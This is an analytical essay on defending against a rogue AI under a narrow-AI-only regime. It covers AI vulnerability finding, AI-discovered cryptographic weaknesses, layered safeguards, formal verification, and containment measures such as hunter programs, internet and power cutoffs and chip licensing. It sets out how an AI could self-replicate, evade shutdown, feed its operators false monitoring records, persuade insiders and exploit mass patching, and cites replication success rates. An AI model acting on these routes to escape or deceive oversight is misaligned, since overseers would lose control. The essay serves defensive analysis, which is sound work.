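Narrow tools have helped people find software flaws for decades. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of slightly malformed inputs and records which ones make it crash. Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, has helped find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 open-source projects. A static analyser searches source code for patterns that often cause trouble, such as copying data into memory without checking that there is room for it. But neither kind of tool has any information about what a program is for. A fuzzer will catch a hospital program that crashes, but not one that lets any visitor read any patient's file, because that program doesn't crash. Finding this kind of flaw takes a person,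 or a general model that can read the code, the manual and the hospital's rules together.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the largest public contest for systems that automatically find and fix software flaws. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help on about 54 million lines of real open-source code, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), of the 63 flaws, the systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The average patch took 45 minutes, and the average task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

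The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, twelve in Java programs and six in C programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists eleven patches for the Java flaws and none for the C flaws. That gap matters because operating systems and the software in much industrial equipment are written in C. The totals also combine the results of all seven teams, so a water company that installed one of the systems should expect it to find fewer flaws. However, these results are from 2025, and general models have improved a great deal since.

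Testing repaired software is partly automatic. A program can rerun thousands of existing checks within minutes, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. Many organisations have therefore waited for others to install a patch first. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, used to wait before installing patches when he ran technology for the city of Chicago and later for a hedge fund, in case a fix broke something else. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that organisations can no longer wait. In November 2026 the NSA told organisations to patch newly found flaws in PHP, the software behind most of the world's websites, or take their systems offline. People had used AI to help find those flaws, and attackers were exploiting them within days.

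One reason for the hurry is that publishing a fix reveals the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and attack the computers that still run the old one. Defenders are therefore most exposed during the fourth step, installation. Phones and web browsers update themselves, but a power station may be able to stop its control computers only during a yearly shutdown, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software in a scanner. Narrow software can list which machines run which version and put the most exposed ones first, but people still have to decide when to shut down systems such as the network that connects a hospital's ventilators.

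Faster tools for the early steps of fixing a flaw therefore have a limited effect on the total time. Suppose that writing a fix takes two weeks, testing it takes one week and installing it everywhere takes sixty days. Cutting the writing time to 45 minutes reduces the total only from 81 days to about 67. An attacker with a general AI can use a flaw as soon as it has built an attack that works.

### What happens when everyone patches at once

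The number of fixes has itself become a problem. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November 2026, according to Goldstein, and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release in October. Suppose a company installs all 1,100 of Microsoft's fixes, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹¹⁰⁰, or about 67%.

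In the middle of that November, a run of failures made this risk look less theoretical. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes inaccessible email, delayed bank payments and a communications failure that grounded aircraft for hours. An internal NSA network also went down. Officials found no sign of an attack. According to *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026), the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that organisations are patching and upgrading at an increasing rate, and he attributed the NSA's failure to PHP-related maintenance. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", according to *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

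According to Goldstein, the organisations attributed their outages to a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug, so hurried patching does not explain all of them. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, blames decades of underinvestment and postponed maintenance. But old systems and hurried fixes make each other worse. Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can lead to more downtime.

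A rogue AI could exploit this by revealing many real flaws at once, so that defenders damage their own systems in the rush to repair them. It could also tamper with the updates. In 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Installing every fix within hours leaves less time for somebody to notice a bad one. Releasing each update to a small share of machines first is a sensible compromise, and ordinary software can manage that without AI.

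### Whether a ban would allow the best tools

The systems in DARPA's contest relied on general models. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, describes them as drawing on recent advances in AI, particularly large language models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in credit for their models, and the teams sent those models 1.9 million queries in the final round. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, reports that the top two teams spent the most on queries and that the third-placed team spent roughly half as much. Seven teams are too few to prove much, and the best engineers may have found more uses for the models. Still, a strict narrow-only regime would make the winning systems illegal as built if their models exceeded the permitted level.

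Much of the machinery around the language models would remain legal. Of the $359,000 that the teams spent in the final, only $82,000 went on language models. The rest went on ordinary computing, such as running fuzzers and tests. An earlier DARPA contest, in 2016, gives some idea of what could be done without language models. Its machines found flaws, wrote patches and attacked one another with no human help, but they worked on a simplified operating system, with programs that the organisers had written for the contest and that were far smaller and tidier than real software.

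Ali Nouri, a molecular biologist who served in the Biden administration, argues in *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) that governments should pay for models built to recognise and stop threats, because off-the-shelf chatbots will not defend the power grid. His best examples are detectors that learn what normal activity looks like. Banks already use them to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and a detector trained on a grid's usual readings could flag odd voltages before equipment burns out. These detectors would be legal under almost any ban, although an attacker who could practise against a copy might find a blind spot, as the attackers of the Go programs did. Nouri also cites DARPA's contest as proof that specialised systems work, but this example is far less convincing because those systems got much of their skill from general models.

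Compliant states could try to replace the general models with one trained mainly on code. StarCoder2, a programming model that an open research project released in 2024, is a precedent of about the right size. It has 15 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and was trained on about 4.3 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 1.5 × 10¹⁰ × 4.3 × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP. This is below the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ but high enough to need approval from the inspectors. StarCoder2 was much weaker than the leading general models of its time, so a successor would depend on better methods, and the draft restricts research into some of those. A model trained on code also picks up a fair amount of English from the comments, so inspectors might reasonably question whether it was still narrow.

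A fair comparison between a specialist and a general model would give both the same unfamiliar software and the same budget, with no hint of where the flaw was. Small models can look impressive when shown only the faulty piece of code, because choosing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw. The difference also depends on the kind of flaw. A specialist can learn to spot a missing memory check because it looks much the same in a browser and a pump controller. Finding a flaw in how three services from different companies trust one another takes wider knowledge, so a strict ban would probably hurt defenders most there.

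Milder bans, such as the MIRI draft, cause defenders less trouble because they leave existing general models in use. A ban that began in late 2026 would leave defenders with much better tools than one that began in 2024. Those tools would then improve slowly, while a defector's might improve faster.

### Weaknesses that the experts had missed

Software flaws are mistakes that a programmer can correct. Flaws in the mathematics behind encryption and digital signatures are worse, because every program that uses it correctly has them too. Digital signatures also protect software updates, since a computer checks the signature to confirm that an update comes from the software's maker. An attacker who could forge signatures could send out malicious updates in the maker's name.

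Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 of computing. It worked mostly on its own, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

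For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, that would cut the time from 585 years to less than five minutes, though real steps take longer and the attack runs for a few hours. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, and short keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Wetmore (2026) notes in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers withdrew it. Nobody had deployed it, so no system was at risk.

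The model behind the HAWK result also made the best known attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster, though the full cipher is unaffected. In July 2026, researchers from several universities and Anthropic released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the full-strength ones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

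People can have trouble keeping up with such results. The model discovered the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. Anthropic sees the same problem in ordinary software, where models report flaws faster than people can sort, confirm and fix them.

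In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The companies had told the US government and are withholding their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the newer US post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to replace their own encryption in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

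States limited to narrow AI might not have learned of these weaknesses first, though human cryptographers might have found them eventually. In 2022, people working without AI broke another candidate scheme, SIKE, in about an hour on a laptop, after it had survived years of study. Conventional mathematical software also tests ideas well once somebody has had them. But apparently nobody had reported the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, although they had been there all along. The two laboratories then found them separately within months, which suggests that any laboratory with a similar model could do the same.

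A defector therefore seems more likely to find a weakness in the codes first. A project with ten thousand hidden chips could easily afford many searches at $100,000 each, and would have no reason to disclose what it found, so compliant states would go on trusting the broken codes. If everyone obeyed the ban, a weakness that nobody could find would do no harm. The ban makes early discovery less likely overall, but more dangerous when it happens. Anthropic and OpenAI cite cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's related argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A treaty that also bound the adversaries would weaken that argument only to the extent that they obeyed it.

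Compliant states could use general models to search for weaknesses before the ban begins. What they learn would remain useful after the models are switched off. They could also make their encryption algorithms easy to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that security specialists now judge readiness by this agility rather than by faith in any one algorithm. Neither precaution protects messages that an attacker has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now so that they can read it later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

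### Limits that bind any attacker

The defences discussed so far depend on skill, and a superintelligent adversary would presumably overcome most of them. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that some defences do not depend on skill, because even a superintelligence must obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They propose treating it like any other opponent in security engineering. Defenders would write down exactly what the attacker can do, then combine building blocks whose strength comes from mathematics or physics into protections that people can use. They offer this as a hypothesis and do not claim that a perfect defence is possible.

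In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. At first AIvan can find keys stored on a networked computer, so they move the keys offline. As they assume increasingly powerful versions of AIvan, they add metal shielding against stray radio signals, then encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they assume AIvan can invent new physics, so they use a one-time pad generated from true randomness. The table lists what each layer depends on and a known way around it.

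| Layer | What it depends on | A known way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys kept offline | No connection for a remote attacker to use | Portable drives carried the Stuxnet worm into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant |
| Metal shielding | Metal blocks radio waves | An insider carries the data out |
| Post-quantum encryption | Nobody knows a fast way to solve certain problems | A new mathematical attack, as with SIKE |
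| One-time pad | The coded message contains no information about its content | Someone uses the same pad twice, or the attacker reads the message before Alice encodes it |

The one-time pad is the only layer whose secrecy does not depend on the attacker's ability. Suppose Alice wants to send HOLD. She and Bob share a list of random numbers from 0 to 25, which begins 3, 5, 16, 19. She moves each letter that many places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, and sends KTBW. Bob moves the letters back. If AIvan tries every possible list, it will find that 3, 5, 16, 19 turns KTBW into HOLD, but also that 5, 11, 10, 18 turns it into FIRE. Every other four-letter word also has a list that produces it. All the lists were equally likely, so even with unlimited computing power, AIvan could not tell from the coded message which word Alice sent.

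But the pad is very inconvenient. It has to be as long as all the messages it will ever protect, somebody has to deliver it safely in advance, and nobody may use any part of it twice. Soviet officials reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages. The pad also doesn't prove who sent a message, so Alice and Bob need a separate check against tampering. A government could use pads for orders to missile crews or reactor operators, but not to run online shopping.

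Limits on computation give weaker protection than the one-time pad. Post-quantum encryption is secure only as long as nobody finds a shortcut, and people trust it because it has survived many attempts to break it. *10 quick takes about AGI* notes that theorems in complexity theory mostly concern methods that must solve every case of a problem exactly, as the problem grows without limit. An attacker needs to solve only the case in front of it. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that such theorems leave out extra hardware and the large gains that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Both arguments oppose the idea that complexity will keep AI weak, which Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not claim. The arguments are still a good reason to prefer the one-time pad where people can manage it.

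The Existential Risk Observatory objects that people of ordinary intelligence have already defeated many of these safeguards, so a superintelligence should be expected to do so too. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and a shielded room or an unbreakable code is no use once somebody persuades a person with access to help. The Observatory also notes that the repeated testing and re-evaluation in the RAND approach could take years, and defenders may not have that long if the AI is improving fast.

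The objection is strong against any single layer but weaker against several at once, since Stuxnet's makers were well-resourced states that prepared for years and were still found out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater mainly claim that each layer takes the attacker time and energy to get through and gives the defenders another chance to notice. That is enough in many cases against an adversary with 2026-level capabilities. It helps against a superintelligent adversary only where the defenders have correctly listed every route in.

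### Software that comes with a proof

Formal verification applies similar thinking to programs. A team writes a precise mathematical statement, called a specification, of what a program must and must not do. The team then proves that the program meets the specification on every possible input, and a small, conventional program checks each step of the proof. Testing can cover only some inputs, because even a routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of them.

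If the proof is right, a whole class of flaws is absent, so even a superintelligent hacker can't find one. The defenders don't need to be as clever as the attacker or guess what it will try.

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, an operating system core that keeps the programs on a computer separate from one another. An Australian group finished the main proof that its code meets its specification in 2009. In a later DARPA project, engineers rebuilt the software of an unmanned helicopter around verified components, including seL4. Professional hackers had six weeks and access to one part of the helicopter's computers, but they failed to reach the flight controls.

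The main obstacle to verifying software is the labor it takes. The proof for seL4 took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, verifying the 54 million lines in DARPA's contest would take more than 120,000 person-years. Engineers therefore verify a small core and design the rest of the system so that a break-in outside the core cannot spread. For example, a dam's control system might keep its ordinary, flawed web page while a verified component blocks any command to open all the gates at once.

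A proof also covers only what its specification says, under the assumptions it makes. A superintelligent attacker would look for places where the real machine doesn't match them. In 2017, researchers at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three verified systems for coordinating groups of computers, and traced them to mistaken assumptions about the unverified software around the proven parts. In 2018, other researchers revealed that most modern processors could leak secrets between programs in a way that few proofs had considered. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* raises the same difficulty with machine-checked proofs in cryptography, where a human expert often has to judge whether the theorem as written is the one that matters.

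Formal verification suits states limited to narrow AI unusually well, because the proof checker contains no AI and a specialised program that searches for proofs does only one job. General models could write verified software faster, but states could have them do it before the ban starts. Nobody would have to trust the models, since the checker works the same way whoever wrote the proof, and the software would stay sound after the models were gone. People would still have to read the specifications very carefully.

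### Persuading the people inside

An AI that cannot break through technical defenses can deceive people who have access. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. The same year, a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a small tool that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it after spending more than two years doing useful volunteer work on the tool to win the maintainer's trust. A rogue AI could work to win the trust of thousands of people at once, for as long as it took.

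Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work, and that every attempt risks exposure. They propose requiring several people to act together, as crews do before launching a nuclear missile. Mathematics can enforce this rule. A bank can split a secret code between two officers by treating the code as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and giving each officer a different point elsewhere on the line. Together the officers can draw the line and find the code, but one point is consistent with every possible code, so a single officer has nothing useful to hand over. Using a curve instead of a line allows the bank to require three or more officers.

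How much this helps depends on how many people hold a share. Suppose there are twenty officers and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of persuading each one. If any one officer can act alone, the attacker has about an 88% chance of success (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the attacker needs three officers, its chance falls to 32%, which is still high. Now suppose that half of the officers who refuse also report the approach, and that the first report ends the attack. An attacker that approaches the officers one by one then has less than a 1% chance of persuading three before someone reports it. Creating a workplace where people can report odd requests without fear of looking foolish therefore gives more protection than requiring a few extra signatures.

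These figures hold only if the officers decide separately. The fraud at Arup worked partly because the employee saw several familiar faces that all seemed to agree. If one forged order from a minister would fool everybody, three signatures protect no better than one. Each officer should confirm an unusual request through a channel the requester did not choose, such as a phone number on paper or a visit.

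The Observatory finds this part of the RAND work stronger than the rest, but doubts that anyone could apply it widely enough. Hackers could turn a vast number of things into weapons, from chemical plants to self-driving cars, and few of the owners think they need protection from a superintelligence. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned organisations in August 2026 that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. That is enough time to require a second signature to use the controls at a few hundred dangerous sites, but rebuilding the software of every hospital and water company would take far longer.

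Requiring several people to agree also slows the defenders. A flaw under active attack may need to be fixed overnight, when three engineers will not always be available to check the fix independently. Organisations could let a single engineer disconnect a machine or return it to its last safe version, but require three to approve the installation of any new code. A rogue AI could still cause shutdowns by alarming individual engineers into disconnecting machines, so hospitals and power stations need a way to keep working by hand.

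## Containing and removing an escaped system

No set of defences keeps every attacker out, but a rogue AI that has broken into other people's computers still has to keep running there. It needs hardware, either money or stolen access, at least one copy of its weights, and usually a few people who help it, knowingly or not. Defenders can contain it by cutting off enough of these to stop it spreading and acting freely. Removing it is much harder because they have to delete every copy.

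### What an escaped system needs

In 2024 the evaluator METR described "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of 86 tests, divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the weights out, getting the copy to run on new computers, and keeping it there for a long time. The five leading models tested could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security. They struggled with the identity checks that companies run on new customers, and with setting up copies that would last.

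Renting hardware is expensive for a system that runs many copies of itself. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model with open weights, runs on two H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). That comes to $44,000 to $70,000 a year for one copy, and $22 million to $35 million for 500 copies on 1,000 chips. An honest agent would have to earn this money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) points out that an agent has no legal identity, so it would have trouble with banks and would probably keep its income in a cryptocurrency wallet. It could then buy computing only from companies that accept cryptocurrency. If governments made every cloud company verify its customers' identities, a large escaped system would have to steal its chips or find people to rent them on its behalf.

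People can also do other work the AI can't, such as replacing failed chips. An AI hiding on a company's servers doesn't need to recruit anyone for this, because the company's technicians maintain the machines without knowing it is there. A system that a defector runs has willing helpers from the start.

Model weights are large, so defenders can slow an escape by limiting outgoing traffic. The Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and copying them over a connection of one gigabit a second takes about 16 minutes. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits a second, copying them would take 26 hours, and a model ten times larger would take 11 days. Ordinary network equipment can enforce such a limit without AI. However, the limit helps only if the weights are secret. In some of Air and colleagues' tests, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of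 copying them from its own machine.

### How well models copy themselves

Air and colleagues tested whether AI agents could break into a server, install a working model there and check that it answered questions. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

| Model | Weights it copied | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% |
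| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

These rates exclude attempts the model refused, which were more than half of the total for GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen model. However, training can remove an open model's refusals.

The copies could also make further copies, though less reliably. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 9% of attempts from the second machine and 6% from the third. If each copy had only one try, a chain of three copies would succeed about once in a thousand attempts (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06). In a separate run, the smaller Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single instruction with no further human help.

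All of this happened under easy conditions. The researchers put one simple flaw in each server, left out the defences a real company would have, and told the agent where to find its target. The server also needed suitable chips, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough.

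In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute says that success on its simplified self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that no model had spontaneously tried to replicate. It has also cautioned that a model which passes tests of every component skill might still fail at the whole task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. That evidence covered models only up to mid-2025, before most of the improvement in the table. Air and colleagues have since shown that models can carry out the whole sequence on weak targets, but nobody has shown that a model could survive for months while people were trying to remove it.

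Whether an escaped system spreads or dies out depends on how fast defenders find each copy. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a week. If defenders remove copies after an average of five days, each leaves about 0.7 successors, and 500 copies shrink to about 17 after ten generations. If removal takes ten days, each copy leaves about 1.4 successors and the 500 grow to nearly 18,000. Ten days is the median time that companies take to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. At this copying rate, defenders can stop the spread without catching every copy quickly, but their average removal time must be under a week, and most companies have taken longer than that to detect an intruder.

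### Programs that crowd out or hunt down

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and poses an imminent threat to people everywhere and to the survival of the US government. Vermeer looks for measures that the United States could take quickly and alone, with worldwide effect. Two of them use narrow AI tools with little or no ability to act on their own.

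The first is "digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and fill processor time with useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. If 99 of them shared a machine equally with one copy of the rogue AI, the copy would run at a hundredth of its normal speed. Legitimate software on the same machine, such as a hospital's booking system, would slow down just as much.

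Digital vermin would have to be good at breaking into computers and able to change themselves as the rogue AI learned to delete them. Vermeer doubts that they could keep up with a sufficiently capable opponent. An off switch would make the vermin easier to clean up afterwards, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it.

The second tool, "hunter/killer AI", would follow the rogue AI from computer to computer and delete it. A crude precedent is Welchia, a worm released in August 2003 that did not use AI. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the harmful Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. But the traffic Welchia created clogged networks, including the US Navy's. Blaster was also an easier target than a rogue AI would be, because it could not adapt to being hunted.

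The main problem Vermeer raises is that a hunter might be unable to beat a rogue AI while staying under control. If a person must approve every deletion and needs a minute to do it, a rogue AI that can move in ten seconds will usually be gone. If the hunter may act without approval, it becomes a program that breaks into strangers' computers, copies itself and adapts to obstacles. It must also resist the rogue AI's attempts to delete it, which may make it hard for its owners to delete too. A second AI could supervise the hunter, but Vermeer warns that the supervision might restrict the hunter too much for it to compete.

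A narrow-only regime makes this harder. Vermeer assumes that the defenders could build a tool with advanced hacking skills, because a rogue AI with those skills would already exist. Under a ban, a defector's success would show that such a system can be built, but the compliant states still wouldn't have one. They might have a narrow program that only searches for known software. If the rogue AI switched from hacking to bribery, the program would need much of the breadth that the ban forbids to keep tracking it.

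Police have used a slower method that is easier to control. In January 2025 the FBI, working with French authorities and with a court's permission, deleted the PlugX spying program from about 4,258 American computers by sending it a self-delete command that its makers had built in. A rogue AI is unlikely to have such a command, but investigators who found a weakness in one copy could use it to delete others, with a person deciding when to act. This seems more realistic for a compliant state than releasing a hunter, at least while the rogue AI changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

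### A thousand stolen chips against a million lawful ones

Vermeer thinks a hunter might still win because it could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find computing power on machines whose owners were trying to remove it. Suppose the rogue AI has stolen 1,000 H100s and the defenders have set aside a million, about a twentieth of the world's frontier AI chips. At two chips per copy, the rogue AI could run 500 copies of the larger Qwen model, while the defenders could run 500,000 programs of the same size.

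Having more chips helps the defenders when the work can be easily split among them. Suppose they want to check a billion computers for traces of the rogue AI, and each check takes ten seconds on one chip. A million chips would finish in under three hours, but a thousand would need 116 days. More chips would also speed up scanning software for flaws and trying possible repairs.

How much the defenders' thousandfold advantage in computing power matters also depends on what the chips are running. If a narrow tool needs 50 times as much computing as the rogue AI to find the same flaw, the advantage shrinks to twentyfold, and if it needs a thousand times as much, the advantage is gone. A narrow tool could never find some flaws, however long it ran. Vermeer's argument assumes that ability grows with computing power, which is more plausible if both sides run similar models. The MIRI draft would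 let the defenders run general models from before the ban, but under a strict narrow-only regime they would get much less out of the same hardware.

The time people take to make decisions also limits how fast defenders can respond. Suppose a response would take 100 hours with 1,000 chips, with 90 hours for computing and ten for decisions by judges, managers and engineers. With a thousand times as many chips, the computing would take about five minutes, but the whole response would still take just over ten hours, making it only about ten times faster. Defenders also can't check a billion computers without the owners' permission or legal authority.

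A larger problem is that the rogue AI may only need to keep one copy hidden, even if the defenders have more computing power. If the defenders have an independent 99% chance of finding each of 500 copies, their chance of finding them all is less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰). To have a 95% chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one. Identical copies would be easier to find because one search pattern could match them all, but Air and colleagues found that the agents set up their copies in many different ways.

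The ratio can also change. If the number of stolen chips doubled every week and nobody took any back, 1,000 would become a million in ten weeks, provided there were enough vulnerable machines. The defenders' lead therefore helps most at the start, and against an adversary with 2026-level capabilities that has to work in the open. It helps little against a superintelligent adversary that needs to persuade only one person, which might take a few chips running for an afternoon.

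### Disconnecting the internet

If defenders can't delete the copies, they may be able to stop them communicating. Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet worldwide and finds serious problems with each.

| Method | What the United States would have to do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that tell networks where to send traffic | Control nearly all the large backbone companies at once, many of them foreign | A capable AI could set up routes through smaller or private networks |
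| Shut down the system that turns web names into numerical addresses | Control the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers, nine of them based in the United States | Stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI can use the numbers directly |
| Unplug the physical connections | Disable more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables | Traffic could use private links and satellites |

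Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. That could slow a rogue AI's spread without stopping it. The disruption would harm people sooner than it hindered the AI, since payments, traffic control and much of industry depend on the network. None of the three methods deletes copies of the AI, so the defenders would still have to find them, and organise the search without the internet.

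Vermeer's last resort is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, a building with metal walls and no windows cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. The pulse would probably do more harm to the power grid that people rely on. Other nuclear powers could not distinguish the explosions from the start of a war. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option.

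Vermeer finds AI tools the most promising of the global options, though highly speculative, and concludes that prevention is paramount. That conclusion rests on the extreme case, because the paper deliberately leaves out the less drastic steps that people would try first, such as isolating one network or turning off one data centre.

### Cutting the power

US officials might not be able to turn off even a single data centre in time. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped system. The study focuses on a moderately dangerous system because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

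In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a leading company's model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The leading company has no control over the adapted version. Nobody has a full list of the passwords and accounts the agent has created, so revoking the known ones would not be enough.

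Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses: monitoring, voluntary disconnection, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data centre, forced disconnection from the network, and disconnection from the electricity grid. If the companies refuse to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time. Cutting grid power is at best a weak last resort. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials may also not know which building to cut off, because a model can run at many sites that are too small to have trained it.

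The steps can fail together. A developer might hesitate for commercial reasons, or officials might disagree about whether the system was out of control. In an ordinary accident, such failures would look like bad luck, but a capable AI could cause them by deceiving or threatening the people involved. Colgan and colleagues also warn that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere before anyone issues the order.

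The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu co-introduced, would make companies build a way to shut their systems down. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes it. One danger is that an attacker who captured such a switch could turn off systems that hospitals or power companies depend on. Frazier objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that nobody has settled who would use the switch, what it would turn off or when its use would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who decides and too little on how to carry out the decision.

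States that agreed to a ban could fix much of this beforehand. They could require every large data centre to give inspectors a physical switch that cuts the site off from the grid, its generators and the network at once. That would deal with a rogue AI that hijacked declared chips, but not with a defector's hidden building. States would have to treat that building as a covert project, with the risks of using force.

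### Chips that need a licence to run

An off switch works only if somebody knows where the chips are. An alternative is to make chips that stop unless they regularly receive permission to run. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends hardware that requires autonomous systems to obtain cryptographic authorisation. He also argues that an emergency mechanism should leave systems disconnected if it fails.

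The scheme could be applied to AI chips without involving any AI. The maker would give each chip an identity number and a protected component that can check a regulator's digital signature. The regulator would send the owner a signed licence that is valid for that chip and for a certain number of operations, perhaps a month's worth. The chip would count its operations and stop when the licence ran out. A thief who took 1,000 chips from a warehouse would therefore have at most a month's use of them at full speed, even if nobody found the thief.

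Expiring chip licences work less well if a rogue AI hijacks chips without moving them. The lawful owner doesn't know about the intruder and keeps renewing the licences, so the regulator must first learn which machines to refuse. In an emergency it could stop issuing licences altogether, but some chips would run for another month. One-day licences would stop them sooner, but a two-day failure at the regulator would then shut down every AI service in the country, and an attacker might try to cause one.

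The scheme also depends on the signature being impossible to forge, which looks less certain after the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. A defector with a good laboratory might open its chips and disable the counter. The largest gap is that existing chips have no such mechanism, and their makers may not be able to add one securely through an update. Air and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen models can run on consumer graphics cards, which a rule for data-centre chips would not cover. Licensing would be most useful in a ban that lasted many years, because the old chips would wear out.

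### Deciding how far to go

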